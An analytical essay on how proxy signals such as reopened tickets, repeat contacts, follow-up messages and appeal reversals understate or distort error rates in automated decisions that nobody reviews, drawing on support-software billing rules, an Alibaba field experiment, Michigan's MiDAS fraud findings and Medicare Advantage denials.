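# Proxy signals of error in automated decisions that nobody reviews

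## What an automated error is and how a later signal can reveal it

Many organisations let software handle routine cases, such as closing support tickets, denying insurance or benefits claims, and approving payments, with no person checking the result. Some of these results are wrong, but the organisation running the software (its operator) learns of a mistake only when something happens later, such as a customer writing again, a claimant appealing, or a bank taking back a payment. Operators often use such events to measure how often their systems err. This measure can be poor, because an error leads to a recorded event only if it hurts somebody who then does something about it.

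Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that it charged her twice for one order. The shop's support system mistakes the second charge for a temporary hold on her card, sends her a help article about how holds disappear within a few days, and closes the ticket. The shop's own payment records show two completed charges, so the answer is wrong. The shop could find out if she replies, which would reopen the ticket, or if she telephones or asks her bank to reverse the charge. An accountant might also notice the extra payment at the end of the month. But she might say nothing and shop elsewhere. Or she might never look at her card statement, in which case the shop keeps the money and the ticket stays marked as solved.

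The closed ticket is an *automated resolution*, a case that a system decides or closes with no person reviewing the result. It is also a *true error*, a resolution that a competent reviewer, applying the stated rule to the information available at the time, would call wrong. The reply would have been correct if the second charge had still been pending when the system sent it, even if the bank had completed the charge a week later and the customer had lost the same money. Similarly, if the shop's policy bars refunds after 30 days, a refusal on day 31 is not an error, however harsh the policy. A *proxy signal* is a later recorded event, such as a reopened ticket, that the operator takes as a sign that a resolution was wrong. The operator counts signals only for a set period after each resolution, called the *observation window*.

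Commercial counts of resolutions use looser definitions. Under pricing rules that the support-software company Zendesk introduced in August 2024, a conversation with a bot could count as an automated resolution after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI check had found the bot's response relevant. One class of automatic reply needed no such check and could count after 72 hours without a reply from the customer or a public reply from staff. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) separates "contained" resolutions, which the AI handles without human involvement or follow-up, from "verified" ones, where additional signals confirm a satisfactory outcome. Both now count towards the headline resolution rate, but the company bills only for the verified ones. A customer's silence is weak evidence that the problem was solved. In a comment under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI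 agents and automated resolutions*, one customer reported looking at 100 real tickets and finding that about 30% had not in fact been resolved automatically. This is a single firm's anecdote, but the commenter described a plausible mechanism: response times in peak season could exceed 72 hours, so a ticket still waiting for an answer might be counted as solved.

### Wrong refusals, wrong approvals and unsolved problems

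A *wrong refusal* withholds something from a person who is entitled to it, or penalises a person who has done nothing wrong. That person is harmed by the error and can appeal. A *wrong approval* grants something the rule does not allow, such as a payment to a fraudster. The recipient gains from the error and has good reason to keep quiet, so someone else has to report it, perhaps the cardholder whose money was taken or an auditor. The double charge is a third kind of error, a *problem left unsolved*, in which the system gave useless advice instead of granting or denying a request. The customer still has the problem but has no decision to appeal, so the most likely sign of the error is another message from the customer.

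The decision can also determine what anyone can observe afterwards. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Labels are *selective* when the decision determines which cases have a correct answer on record. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would have returned for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from small loans. A lender's repayment data shows a wrong approval when the borrower defaults, but it has no trace of a wrong refusal because the applicant has no loan to repay. The applicant bears most of the harm from that refusal. Reweighting the recorded cases to represent the missing ones works only if every type of case has some chance of a recorded answer. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018),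 in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, note that some types have no chance, such as New Hampshire defendants arrested for murder, who may be ineligible for release. A system that applies a fixed rule makes this worse because it refuses every case of a given type. When a human decided using unrecorded information, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only partial identification, which gives a range of possible values instead of a single figure.

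A recorded outcome can also be a poor stand-in for the real one. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this *outcome measurement error*, a systematic difference between what people care about and what the data contain. The same data can be both incomplete and a poor stand-in. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) describes a university that wants to admit students on potential, uses grades to measure it, and has grades only for the students it admitted. *Ground(less) Truth* recommends exposing such problems with a thought experiment called the "Oracle Test", in which one imagines a model that predicts the stand-in perfectly and asks what worries remain. For example, a shop that could predict every reopened ticket would still know nothing about the customers who never write back.

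### The chain from error to signal

Sociologists of law have an account of how people come to complain that applies well to automated errors. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divide the process into naming (recognising an experience as harmful), blaming (holding somebody responsible) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). In their example, shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years, and asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they stopped doing so. Felstiner and colleagues hold that only a small fraction of harmful experiences ever become disputes, and that most drop out early, before any institution hears of them.

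For an error to become a countable signal, the affected person has to get through five steps:

1. notice that something is wrong;
2. blame the decision for it;
3. think that acting is worth the trouble;
4. act through a channel that the operator records;
5. do so within the observation window.

A break at any step hides the error.

Michigan's unemployment agency is a well-documented case of failure at the first step. In 2013 the state switched to the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could find a claimant guilty of fraud with no person involved. Failing to return a questionnaire or giving certain answers to multiple-choice questions led to a fraud finding, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The state's Auditor General found that many of the accused never received a notice, the radio network Michigan Public (2016) reported. Michigan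 Public (2015) described the case of David Vela, an electrician who learned he had been accused when a quarter of his pay began to disappear each week. The agency had sent its notice to the wrong address two years earlier.

Even when the harm is obvious, the person affected may not trace it to an automated error. The customer with the double charge may suspect her bank. A claimant whose refusal letter cites a rule may assume the system applied it correctly, and may be unable to check.

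There are good survey figures on the next two steps, though they cover purchases of every kind, not automated decisions in particular. In *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024*, Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues (2025) asked people in the UK about problems with goods and services over twelve months. People took no action on 22% of the problems they reported. The most common reason was that the problem was not serious enough (27% of the problems without action), followed by the belief that action would fail (21%). Some of the problems that people gave up on in advance involved expensive products. The median product value was £189 where people expected to fail, compared with £100 for problems they acted on and £30 for those they thought too minor.

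When people acted, they contacted the seller directly in 75% of cases. They also left an online review (14%) or asked friends and family for help (10%), and some did more than one of these. Since people acted in 78% of cases, a little under 60% of noticed problems reached the business directly. That figure overstates how many problems would show up as signals, because a telephone call that nobody links to the closed ticket isn't counted. It also leaves out problems that people never noticed. The British trading-standards body CTSI stresses that the survey covers only known or perceived harm, and that the true scale is probably much larger.

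A time limit excludes any signal that arrives after it. A person accused of unemployment fraud in Michigan had 30 days to contest the finding, so someone who first learned of it from a pay slip two years later had missed the deadline. Similarly, a rule that counts only support tickets filed within 72 hours will miss a customer who waits for the next card statement before complaining.

Because the steps follow one another, the losses multiply. If 80% of errors survive each step, the share surviving all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Making one step perfect raises that only to 41%.

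Michigan's unemployment agency later carried out a rare review of decisions that nobody had challenged. Michigan Public (2017) reported that the agency went back over 62,784 fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the accused had not appealed, checking whether the claimant had been overpaid and, if so, had attempted fraud. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those. Investigators had been involved in the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44% of those, according to the business association SBAM, which put the total at 43,928 reversals. Only 4,955 cases from the same period had been resolved through appeals. Even if every one of those appeals exposed a wrong finding, appeals revealed only about a tenth of the wrong findings. The penalty could reach four times the amount of the alleged fraud. The agency was reviewing its own work, but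 it had little motive to exaggerate its errors because the reversals obliged it to refund more than $20.8 million, according to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

### Counting errors and signals

Correct resolutions can also produce signals. A claimant can appeal against a correct refusal, and a customer can reopen a properly solved ticket to ask about something else. Any count of signals therefore mixes errors with false alarms. Suppose a system makes 10,000 resolutions, 5% of them are wrong, and 30% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones produce a signal.

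| | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong resolution | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Correct resolution | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 340 | 9,660 | 10,000 |

Three quantities describe how the signal performs:

- *Sensitivity* (s) is the share of true errors that produce the signal: 150 of 500, or 30%.
- The *false-alarm rate* (f) is the share of correct resolutions that produce the signal anyway: 190 of 9,500, or 2%.
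- *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of signalled cases that are true errors: 150 of 340, or 44%.

Correct resolutions outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, more than half of the signals come from cases in which the system made no mistake. The operator sees only the bottom row of the table. To fill in the rows above it, experts have to check a *reviewed sample*, a set of resolutions examined regardless of which signals they produced.

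Write p for the true error rate and q for the signal rate, the share of all resolutions that produce a signal. Then

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

The term s·p represents signals from errors, and f·(1 − p) represents signals from correct resolutions. In the example, q = 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.034, which matches the 340 signals in 10,000.

Now let the system get twice as bad, so that p rises from 5% to 10%. The 1,000 errors produce 300 signals and the 9,000 correct resolutions produce 180, for a total of 480. Errors have gone up by 100% and signals by 41%. The reason is easier to see with the terms rearranged:

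q = f + (s − f)·p

Because of false alarms, a system that made no errors would still generate 200 signals, and each additional hundred errors adds only 28 more. With these values of s and f, the signal rate q is higher than the error rate p when fewer than about 2.8% of resolutions are wrong and lower when more are, so q is not a safe lower bound for p. This arithmetic assumes that s and f are fixed, but in practice sensitivity can change, sometimes just as errors are rising.

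### Three uses of a signal

An operator who wants to find and correct individual errors needs a high PPV. Low sensitivity is tolerable, since every error found is a gain. In the example, a reviewer who opens all 340 signalled cases finds 150 errors. A reviewer who opened cases at random would need to open about 3,000 to find as many. Appeals in Michigan were a high-PPV signal. According to the Auditor General, only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, so an appealed finding was very probably wrong.

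To track a trend, the operator need not know s or f, but both must stay steady, and s must be well above f or the errors will barely move the total. The volume must also be high enough for a change to stand out from chance. At 1,000 resolutions a week, the example normally gives 34 signals, and chance alone would shift that figure by about six in either direction. If errors doubled, the figure would rise to 48, which might be chance in a single week but would be hard to dismiss if it lasted several weeks.

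Estimating the error rate is the most demanding use, because the operator must know s and f at least roughly before solving the identity for p. A signal that is excellent for finding individual errors can be useless for estimating the rate. About 7% of Michigan's fraud findings in the period went through appeals. Using that figure as the error rate would have made the system look fairly reliable, but the later review reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed.

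## Reopened tickets, repeat contacts and follow-up messages

A customer whose problem remains unsolved may get in touch again, and how the operator records this depends on where the message or call arrives. If the customer with the double charge replies to the help article after the shop has closed her ticket, her reply puts the case back in the queue, and it becomes a *reopened ticket*. If she telephones instead, the shop opens a new case and her call is a *repeat contact*, meaning a second contact by the same person about the same issue within the observation window. If the chat is still open and she answers that the second charge is not a hold, her answer is a *follow-up message*, meaning another message in the same conversation.

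Correct answers trigger some of these events more often than others. In many ticket systems, any reply reopens a ticket, even a thank-you. Repeat contacts take more effort, but customers also make them when they dislike a correct answer. Follow-up messages take almost no effort to send, and many successful conversations contain several, so they probably have the highest false-alarm rate.

*First-contact resolution* is the share of problems that a customer's first contact settles. Operators commonly estimate it as the share of contacts that no repeat contact follows, which is 100% minus the repeat-contact rate. This estimate counts a problem as settled if the customer gives up without making contact again. The result also depends on whether the operator counts problems or contacts. Suppose 100 customers have one problem each, and 80 of them contact a shop once while 20 contact it four times.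 Only 20% of the problems needed more than one contact, but the repeat-contact rate is 37.5% because another contact followed 60 of the 160 contacts.

### Matching the person and the issue

To count repeat contacts, an operator has to decide which contacts come from the same person and which concern the same issue. Identifying the same person is hard when customers change channel. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a post on the user forum of the support software company Intercom, evidueMaker (2026) pointed out that Intercom can link a customer who returns to the same conversation, but someone who emails or telephones three days later starts a new case with no connection to the first. evidueMaker, who disclosed an interest in building a product to measure this, asked whether any business had joined its other records to Intercom's and whether the rate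 of such returns was nearer 2% or 20%. Nobody in the thread had a figure.

One contributor explained how to match resolved conversations with later contacts through other channels. The business exports its resolved conversations with each customer's email address or account number, and exports the contacts from every other channel. It puts the addresses and telephone numbers into one format, then flags any contact by the same customer within 72 hours of the resolution. It repeats this with a seven-day window to see how much the number of flagged contacts changes. Choosing the window is a separate problem. Finally, somebody reads a sample of the flagged contacts and labels each one as the same issue or a new one. The method still misses a customer who writes from a work address the second time, or whose husband calls instead.

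Deciding what counts as the same issue takes judgement. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into checks that software can run, has an unusually explicit rule for counting how often a user has raised one unresolved request. Rewording the request, adding urgency and reporting that the suggested fix failed all count as raising it again. A distinct question does not count, nor does a new requirement that changes what the user wants. Under this rule, the double-charged customer who writes "my bank says both payments went through" is repeating her request, because she has supplied new facts but still needs the same refund. If she asks how to remove her card from the account, the answer is unclear, because she may have a new request or may be giving up on the refund and protecting herself from a third charge.

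Missed matches lower sensitivity, and wrong matches add false alarms. If 40% of wrongly answered customers come back within a week, and the operator can link 60% of them to the first case, sensitivity is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. If 50 of 1,000 resolutions are wrong, that gives 12 genuine signals. Counting every contact from the same person would save the operator from comparing issues, but if one customer in ten writes about something unrelated in a given week, it would also add roughly 95 false alarms.

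Even a correctly matched return can be a false alarm. Another contributor to evidueMaker's thread, whose business has about 2,000 conversations a month, had audited the ones that Intercom's AI agent marked as resolved and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. The contributor thought that in most of these the AI had given a good answer that the customer had not followed or did not like. Some of the customers had then come back through a separate channel and immediately asked for a person. If the contributor is right, these were correct resolutions followed by a repeat contact. But this is the business's own informal judgement, and instructions that customers regularly fail to follow may not be very good answers.

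### Confirmed and assumed resolution

Intercom's AI agent, Fin, is a useful case because the company publishes its rules for interpreting a customer's silence and bills by them. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* gives the current rules. A *confirmed resolution* occurs when the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "that helped". An *assumed resolution* occurs when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Intercom charges $0.99 for either.

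The details matter for anyone who reads the resolution rate as a measure of quality:

- If Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer never replies, Intercom records no resolution and makes no charge.
- If a frustrated customer simply leaves after an answer, Intercom counts a resolution and bills it. When Fin detects the frustration and hands the customer to a person, there is no charge.
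- If the customer asks for a person, Fin requests some details first and the customer then goes quiet, Intercom can still count and bill a resolution.
- If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution, even in a later billing period.

Under the last rule, one proxy signal, the reopened conversation, affects the invoice. Customers who come back through another channel do not affect it. The rule about requests for a person is harder to defend as a measure of quality, because a customer who asks for a person has said that the answer was not enough.

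Intercom puts Fin's average resolution rate at 67% across more than 7,000 customer teams. That average combines confirmed and assumed resolutions, and one business on the forum reported a confirmed rate close to 30%. Satisfied people often leave without saying thank you, so a low confirmed rate doesn't necessarily indicate failure. Intercom also seems to have made confirmation harder. In April 2025 its staff described a "That helped" button, but the current rules mention only written replies.

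Business users have objected to these rules since at least January 2025. One customer, posting as bosbeest (2025) in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, works for a company that supplies photo equipment to theme parks and event venues, which lose sales when the equipment fails. If Fin sent one of these venues through a series of useless checks, the company's staff would step in with the right answer before the venue asked for a person. Intercom then counted the case as resolved by Fin and charged for it, so a human correction, which is good evidence of an error, was recorded as a success. During a server outage, the staff answered each affected customer directly, and according to bosbeest each of those replies also cost about a dollar.

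According to bosbeest, Intercom defended the rule as protection against businesses that might interrupt correct answers to avoid paying. Any rule that lets the buyer cancel a charge carries this risk. Another user suggested that Intercom could waive the charge and investigate only the accounts that override Fin unusually often.

At a company event in May 2025, Intercom announced that a reply from a human teammate would cancel the charge. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025) welcomed the change but complained that the statistics were still wrong. Intercom had marked 16 of 40 recent tickets involving Fin as resolved, and bosbeest judged that Fin had not solved 9 of those 16. By that count, Fin resolved 7 of 40, or 17.5%, instead of the reported 40% (bosbeest's post gives 12.5%, which does not fit the counts). The sample is tiny, and bosbeest was already in dispute with the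 company. Intercom's staff then replied in the thread that the announcement had been a mistake and that a teammate's reply cancels the charge only if the customer has asked for more help. That rule is still on the current page.

On 12 March 2026, Intercom began billing for "outcomes". These include resolutions and handoffs to a person, if the business configured the handoff in advance. Each costs $0.99. The change separates planned handoffs from failures, but it does not change the definition of an assumed resolution.

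Zendesk's 72-hour rule raises the same difficulty. Zendesk (2025) announced that from January 2026 it would automatically bill customers on certain contracts who exceed their allowance of automated resolutions. In May 2026 Zendesk (2026) added a table listing which tickets it had counted and the type of automation behind each. A business can draw a sample of tickets to review from that list, which it could not do from a total on an invoice.

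### Ratings and repeat contact in the Alibaba experiment

Operators often hope that repeat contacts will reveal failures that customers don't report. A large field experiment at Alibaba partly tests this, because it recorded both repeat contacts and customer ratings. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on the shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. After a two-week baseline period, 302 randomly chosen workers used an AI system for the remaining 17 days, while 345 worked without it.

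The AI handled only chats about standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of the total. It identified the issue, asked questions and proposed a solution, following the same written procedures as the human workers. A designated worker supervised each chat and could take over at any point, so these were not fully automated resolutions in the sense used here. Two programs also monitored the chats for signs of frustration or a change in the customer's request. Workers in the control group handled the same kinds of chat themselves.

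Across all chats, 43% led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. Customers rated only 17% of chats, giving an average of 3.57 out of 5. Human workers handled nearly all of these chats, so the high rate of repeat contact is a reason for caution about using it as a sign of automated error. Either the workers left many problems unsolved or customers often came back after a correct answer, and a few persistent customers may account for many of the returns.

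In the chats that were eligible for AI, giving workers the system lowered ratings by 0.412 points. Repeat contact rose by 2.3 percentage points with a standard error of 1.5, too uncertain to distinguish from chance. When Wang and colleagues averaged the data by worker and hour instead of worker and day, the rise was 2.5 points with a standard error of 1.2, which is statistically significant at the 5% level. Although only the second estimate is significant, the two are almost the same size and together suggest a small increase. In the chats that workers still handled themselves, ratings rose by 0.091 points, apparently because the workers had more attention to spare, and repeat contact did not detectably change.

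The researchers grouped the AI chats by how they ended. They matched each one with a human chat from the control group on twelve variables, including the type of issue, the customer's history, and the mood and urgency of the first message. The table gives each group's differences from the matched human chats, with standard errors in brackets.

| How the AI chat ended | Chats | Repeat contact, percentage points | Rating, points out of 5 |
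|---|---|---|---|
| Software passed it to a worker because the request was beyond the AI | 4,879 | +0.4 (0.9) | −0.007 (0.089) |
| Software passed it to a worker because the customer was frustrated | 954 | +6.0 (2.1) | −0.928 (0.176) |
| The supervising worker chose to take over | 1,362 | −3.2 (1.9) | −0.524 (0.185) |
| The AI finished alone | 3,874 | −0.6 (0.9) | −0.858 (0.093) |

The chats in the bottom row are the closest to automated resolution. They took about half as long as comparable chats handled by people, and nearly three-quarters of them concerned payments. Customers disliked them almost as much as the chats that ended in open frustration, but did not come back more often. Wang and colleagues infer that customers probably disliked how the AI communicated, and that the AI solved their problems about as well as a person would have.

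This reading has some support. The AI and the workers followed the same procedures, so their solutions should have been similar in content. Repeat contact could also rise, since it rose by six points among the frustrated customers. But that rise doesn't measure AI failure alone, because the workers who took over those chats also put in less effort, sending fewer messages and offering weaker solutions.

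Alternatively, the AI may have failed more often without a detectable rise in repeat contact. For chats that the AI finished alone, the 95% confidence interval for the change in repeat contact runs from a fall of about 2.4 percentage points to a rise of about 1.2. The number of extra failures that such a rise would imply depends on how much more likely a customer is to return after a failure than after a success, which is the gap s − f from the earlier identity. If the gap is 20 points, a rise of 1.2 points means 6 more failures per hundred chats, and if it is 5 points, 24 more. The experiment did not measure the gap, so the null result, though it looks precise, is compatible with a large difference in quality.

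A further problem is that these chats are only the ones in which nobody protested enough to trigger the monitoring software and no supervisor saw a reason to intervene. The matched human chats were not filtered this way. Customers who quietly accept a poor answer may well be the ones who don't come back afterwards, and matching on information from the start of the chat cannot correct for that. The filter also removed difficult requests, so if the AI had been as good as the workers, one might expect its remaining customers to have returned less often than the matched ones.

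A rough check is to average the paper's four matched estimates, weighted by number of chats. This gives a change in repeat contact of about +0.1 points, compared with +2.3 in the randomised comparison, and a change in ratings of −0.45, close to the randomised −0.41. The matched estimates therefore reproduce the fall in ratings but not the rise in repeat contact. The uncertainty is wide enough for this to be chance, and the two analyses weight the chats differently, but the same pattern would also appear if matching had hidden some failures.

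An example chat in the paper's appendix shows how such a failure could go unnoticed. A customer who had paid 653 received a refund of only 598 and asked why. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The customer asked again, and a human worker found a missing fee and refunded the rest. The customer stayed calm throughout, scoring no more than 2 on a five-point scale of negative feeling. If the customer had believed the AI and left, the chat would have been counted among those the AI finished alone, probably with no repeat contact.

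Communication style may still explain much of the fall in ratings, but the data on repeat contact do little to support that explanation over the alternative. Wang and colleagues compared duration, repeat contact and ratings, none of which shows directly whether an answer was right. To judge that, experts would have to read a sample of the chats without knowing who had handled them.

### Self-service and satisfaction at Nubank

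Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million customers, reports measures that also depend on how it passes cases to people. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) tracked two main figures. The *self-service rate* is the share of support needs that automated channels resolve without passing the customer to a person. The *transactional net promoter score* comes from a survey, sent straight after the conversation, that asks how likely the customer is to recommend the service. The researchers warn that a company can usually raise the survey score by accepting a lower self-service rate, for example by transferring hard cases and frustrated users to people, leaving the AI with the easy ones. A change in either figure alone is therefore hard to interpret.

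In randomised tests, the survey score of Nubank's agent for questions about card delivery rose by 37 percentage points over earlier versions, and its self-service rate rose by 29. Part of the gain in self-service came about because the later versions could order a replacement card and the first one could not. Among Nubank's four other agents, survey scores rose by 4.5 to 40 points. Self-service rose in three, by 2.9 to 7.5 points, and fell by 1.5 in the fourth, a drop the researchers attribute to temporary technical faults. They also report that the "return rate" for the debt-management agent improved, but they do not define the term or give a figure.

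Unlike most operators, Gupta and colleagues compared these online measures with a separate assessment of errors. They built AI judges to check conversations for specific faults, such as failing to look up delivery data, and tuned them to match the majority verdicts of three human analysts. Among successive versions of the card-delivery agent, those with fewer faults tended to have higher survey scores and self-service rates. This suggests that the measures can help an operator tell whether a new version is better. It does not give the sensitivity of either measure, because the comparison is between whole versions rather than individual conversations, and the judges agreed with the analysts in only 73% to 89% of cases.

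Both measures also miss what happens after the conversation ends. A customer who hears that a new card is on its way may give a high score before finding out whether it arrives. A contributor to evidueMaker's thread pointed out that a customer can likewise leave happy whether or not the payment system issued the refund the AI promised.

### Follow-up messages compared with users' own accounts

At least one study directly compares follow-up messages with failures that users reported. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that let people submit a ChatGPT conversation with a rating and notes on what they had wanted and how it went. Twenty-six college students took part for two weeks. After removing conversations whose links no longer worked, the researchers had 194 from 25 students. Two coders read each student's notes and then the transcript, and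 recorded a failure only if the notes or the rating showed that the student's goal had not been met.

Of these conversations, 61.5% contained at least one follow-up. Students reported failure in 30.0% of the conversations with a follow-up and 12.0% of those without. These percentages fit 195 conversations, one more than the stated total, and imply the following counts.

| | Follow-up | No follow-up | Total |
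|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Did not fail | 84 | 66 | 150 |
| Total | 120 | 75 | 195 |

As a signal of failure, a follow-up therefore had a sensitivity of 36/45, or 80%, a false-alarm rate of 84/150, or 56%, and a PPV of 36/120, or 30%. Because false alarms were so common, a reviewer who picked only conversations with a follow-up would find 30 failures in every hundred, compared with 23 if they picked at random. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that extended interaction is a sign of difficulty. This is true on average in their data, but 70% of the conversations with a follow-up succeeded.

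The absence of a follow-up is not much more informative, since students judged 12% of conversations without one to be failures. Length can also mislead in both directions. One student sent 16 follow-ups, rated the conversation 4 out of 5 and noted that the answers were wrong about a tenth of the time. Another stopped a long coding session because continuing seemed like too much work.

These estimates are rough. With only 45 failures, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 66% to 89%, and the true uncertainty is larger because each student contributed several conversations. The students also chose which conversations to submit. The researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on, good or bad, so routine exchanges are probably missing. If many of those were short successes, the false-alarm rate in everyday use would be lower. Task difficulty may also explain some of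 the link between follow-ups and failure. Coding conversations had a follow-up 80% of the time and failed 32% of the time, compared with 31% and 15% for brainstorming.

The coding is also somewhat circular, because two categories of failure are defined partly by the user trying again. One, with 10 cases, covers conversations that reach no usable result despite repeated attempts. The other, with 15, covers misunderstandings in which the user has to restate or redirect the request. If all 25 contained a follow-up, as these definitions suggest, then 11 of the other 20 failures did, or 55%, which is practically the same as the 56% among successful conversations. Follow-ups would then help detect failures in which the user noticed a misunderstanding and tried again, but would be useless for the rest, including most factual errors.

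Students were also least likely to report factual errors, because they had to notice one first. The researchers found only seven and treat that count as a lower bound. The 80% is therefore the share of noticed failures that led to a follow-up, and the share for all errors, noticed or not, is probably lower.

### What users' messages reveal about failure

The content of a follow-up message should be more informative than the fact that it was sent. A user who writes "that's wrong" gives better evidence of an error than one who asks a second question, but few users are that explicit. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used AI models to label 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. They labeled 62,557 of the conversations as containing a failure. In 79% of the failures the user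 gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and 9% were mixed. Counting any overt sign as the signal gives a sensitivity of about 21%.

This need not contradict the 80% from Ojewale and colleagues, because the two figures measure different things. The students' figure counts any further message and covers only failures that the students recognised. In WildChat the signal is an overt sign of trouble, and the failures include many that the user may never have noticed. Also, 63% of WildChat conversations contain only one message from the user, so there is no later message in which the user could have objected. When Potts and Sudhof excluded these conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign dropped to 50%.

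The 79% depends heavily on the AI labels. If the models labelled an acceptable answer as a failure, it would nearly always count as invisible, because a satisfied user has no reason to complain. The overall failure rate of 63% is high enough to make this a serious concern. But even if 20,000 of the invisible failures were mislabelled in this way, the invisible share would only fall to 69%. The two main labelling models agreed on 94% of cases when given short summaries of signs in each conversation, but on only 86% when given the transcripts. Even where they agreed, both could have made the same mistake.

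The most common pattern among the failures was what Potts and Sudhof call "the walkaway". *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) gives the signs to look for: the user's goal remains unmet, the final answer does not fully address it, and no further message follows. Someone who sees only that the user left after an answer cannot tell this apart from an assumed resolution. Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026), in *TRACE*, which describes an Amazon system for tracing failures to faulty instructions or documents, even list abandoning a session among the *explicit* signs of dissatisfaction. So the same event can count as a complaint in one company's system and as a billable success in another's. The published tests of TRACE used 75 synthetic conversations, so they cannot settle which interpretation is more often right. (Customers who leave for good raise further problems.)

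Better models fail less often, but it is unclear whether users notice a larger share of the remaining failures. Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 single-message conversations again. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority of the failures that remained were still invisible. The design almost guaranteed the second result, because no user saw the new answers or could object to them.

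Visible failures were most strongly associated with conversations about software development, where users can run the code and are often expert enough to spot a mistake. An operator who compares complaint rates across subjects may therefore find the highest rates where errors are easiest to detect.

When users do react, software has trouble recognising it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. They counted a message as negative feedback if it reworded the request, pointed out a mistake, corrected one or asked for missing information. More than half of the later messages contained feedback, and very little of it was positive. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to find the feedback, it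 caught 36% of it, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. Newer models would presumably do better, but at a 36% detection rate, an operator whose users object to half of all failures would see only 18% of them.

Praise is also an unreliable sign of success. Liu and colleagues found that the requests leading to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. When they read these requests, they saw that users often praised a model for complying with an inappropriate one. Complying is an error if the operator's rules forbid such answers.

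*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured a matching weakness in negative feedback. An AI model classified only 47.9% of the pieces of negative feedback as applying to every user with the same question, and a human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. An example of the remaining feedback is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should have been vegan. The first recipe was not an error by the standard used here, because nothing in the request ruled out cheese. If the same proportions held on a support desk, about half of all complaints detected this way would be false alarms.

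The same researchers nevertheless make a good case for using user feedback as evidence. They had models revise faulty answers, both with and without seeing the user's objection. In real conversations, a stronger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, and a weaker model in 53% with it and 26% without. An AI judge decided whether each problem had been fixed, and human checkers agreed with it only weakly on the real conversations, so the exact figures are doubtful. Feedback also helped both models in tests with planted errors, where the judge and the human checkers agreed much more.

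Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases that only the revision made with feedback had fixed, and asked another AI judge which of the two answers was better. In real conversations, it chose the corrected answer 34% of the time for the stronger model's revisions and 54% for the weaker model's. An operator who uses an AI judge to screen complaints may therefore reject some justified ones, particularly those about faults the judge would not have found without the user's help.

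## Decisions reversed on appeal

A reversal on appeal is usually better evidence of an error than a reopened ticket or an angry reply, because somebody has to decide the case again, whereas a complaint shows only that somebody objects. But appeal statistics cover only the decisions that people chose to contest, so the *overturn rate* (the share of appealed decisions that are reversed) can be far higher or lower than the share of all decisions that were wrong.

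The best evidence on the gap comes from Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. The government pays an insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer can gain by refusing care. For many expensive services, a doctor must get the insurer's approval in advance, a step known as *prior authorization*. Clinical staff review many of these requests, some insurers use AI to help, and software processes many of the later claims for payment. The figures below therefore include human as well as automated decisions.

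In 2024 the insurers decided 52.8 million requests and refused 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health-policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that people appealed. Multiplying the two gives the share of all refusals that ended in a reversal:

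0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093, or about 9%

Readers can easily confuse the share of appealed denials that insurers reverse (81%) with the share of all denials that they reverse (9%). Potter (2026), in *Half of Denials Get Reversed*, describes a Bloomberg analysis in which patients who appealed won about half the time, but the title applies that rate to all denials. If patients appealed 11.5% of denials and won half of those appeals, insurers would have reversed about 6% of denials.

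Neither percentage is an error rate. The 81% would equal the error rate only if the appealed refusals were typical of the rest, and the 9% only if every reversal exposed an error and every wrongly refused patient had appealed and won.

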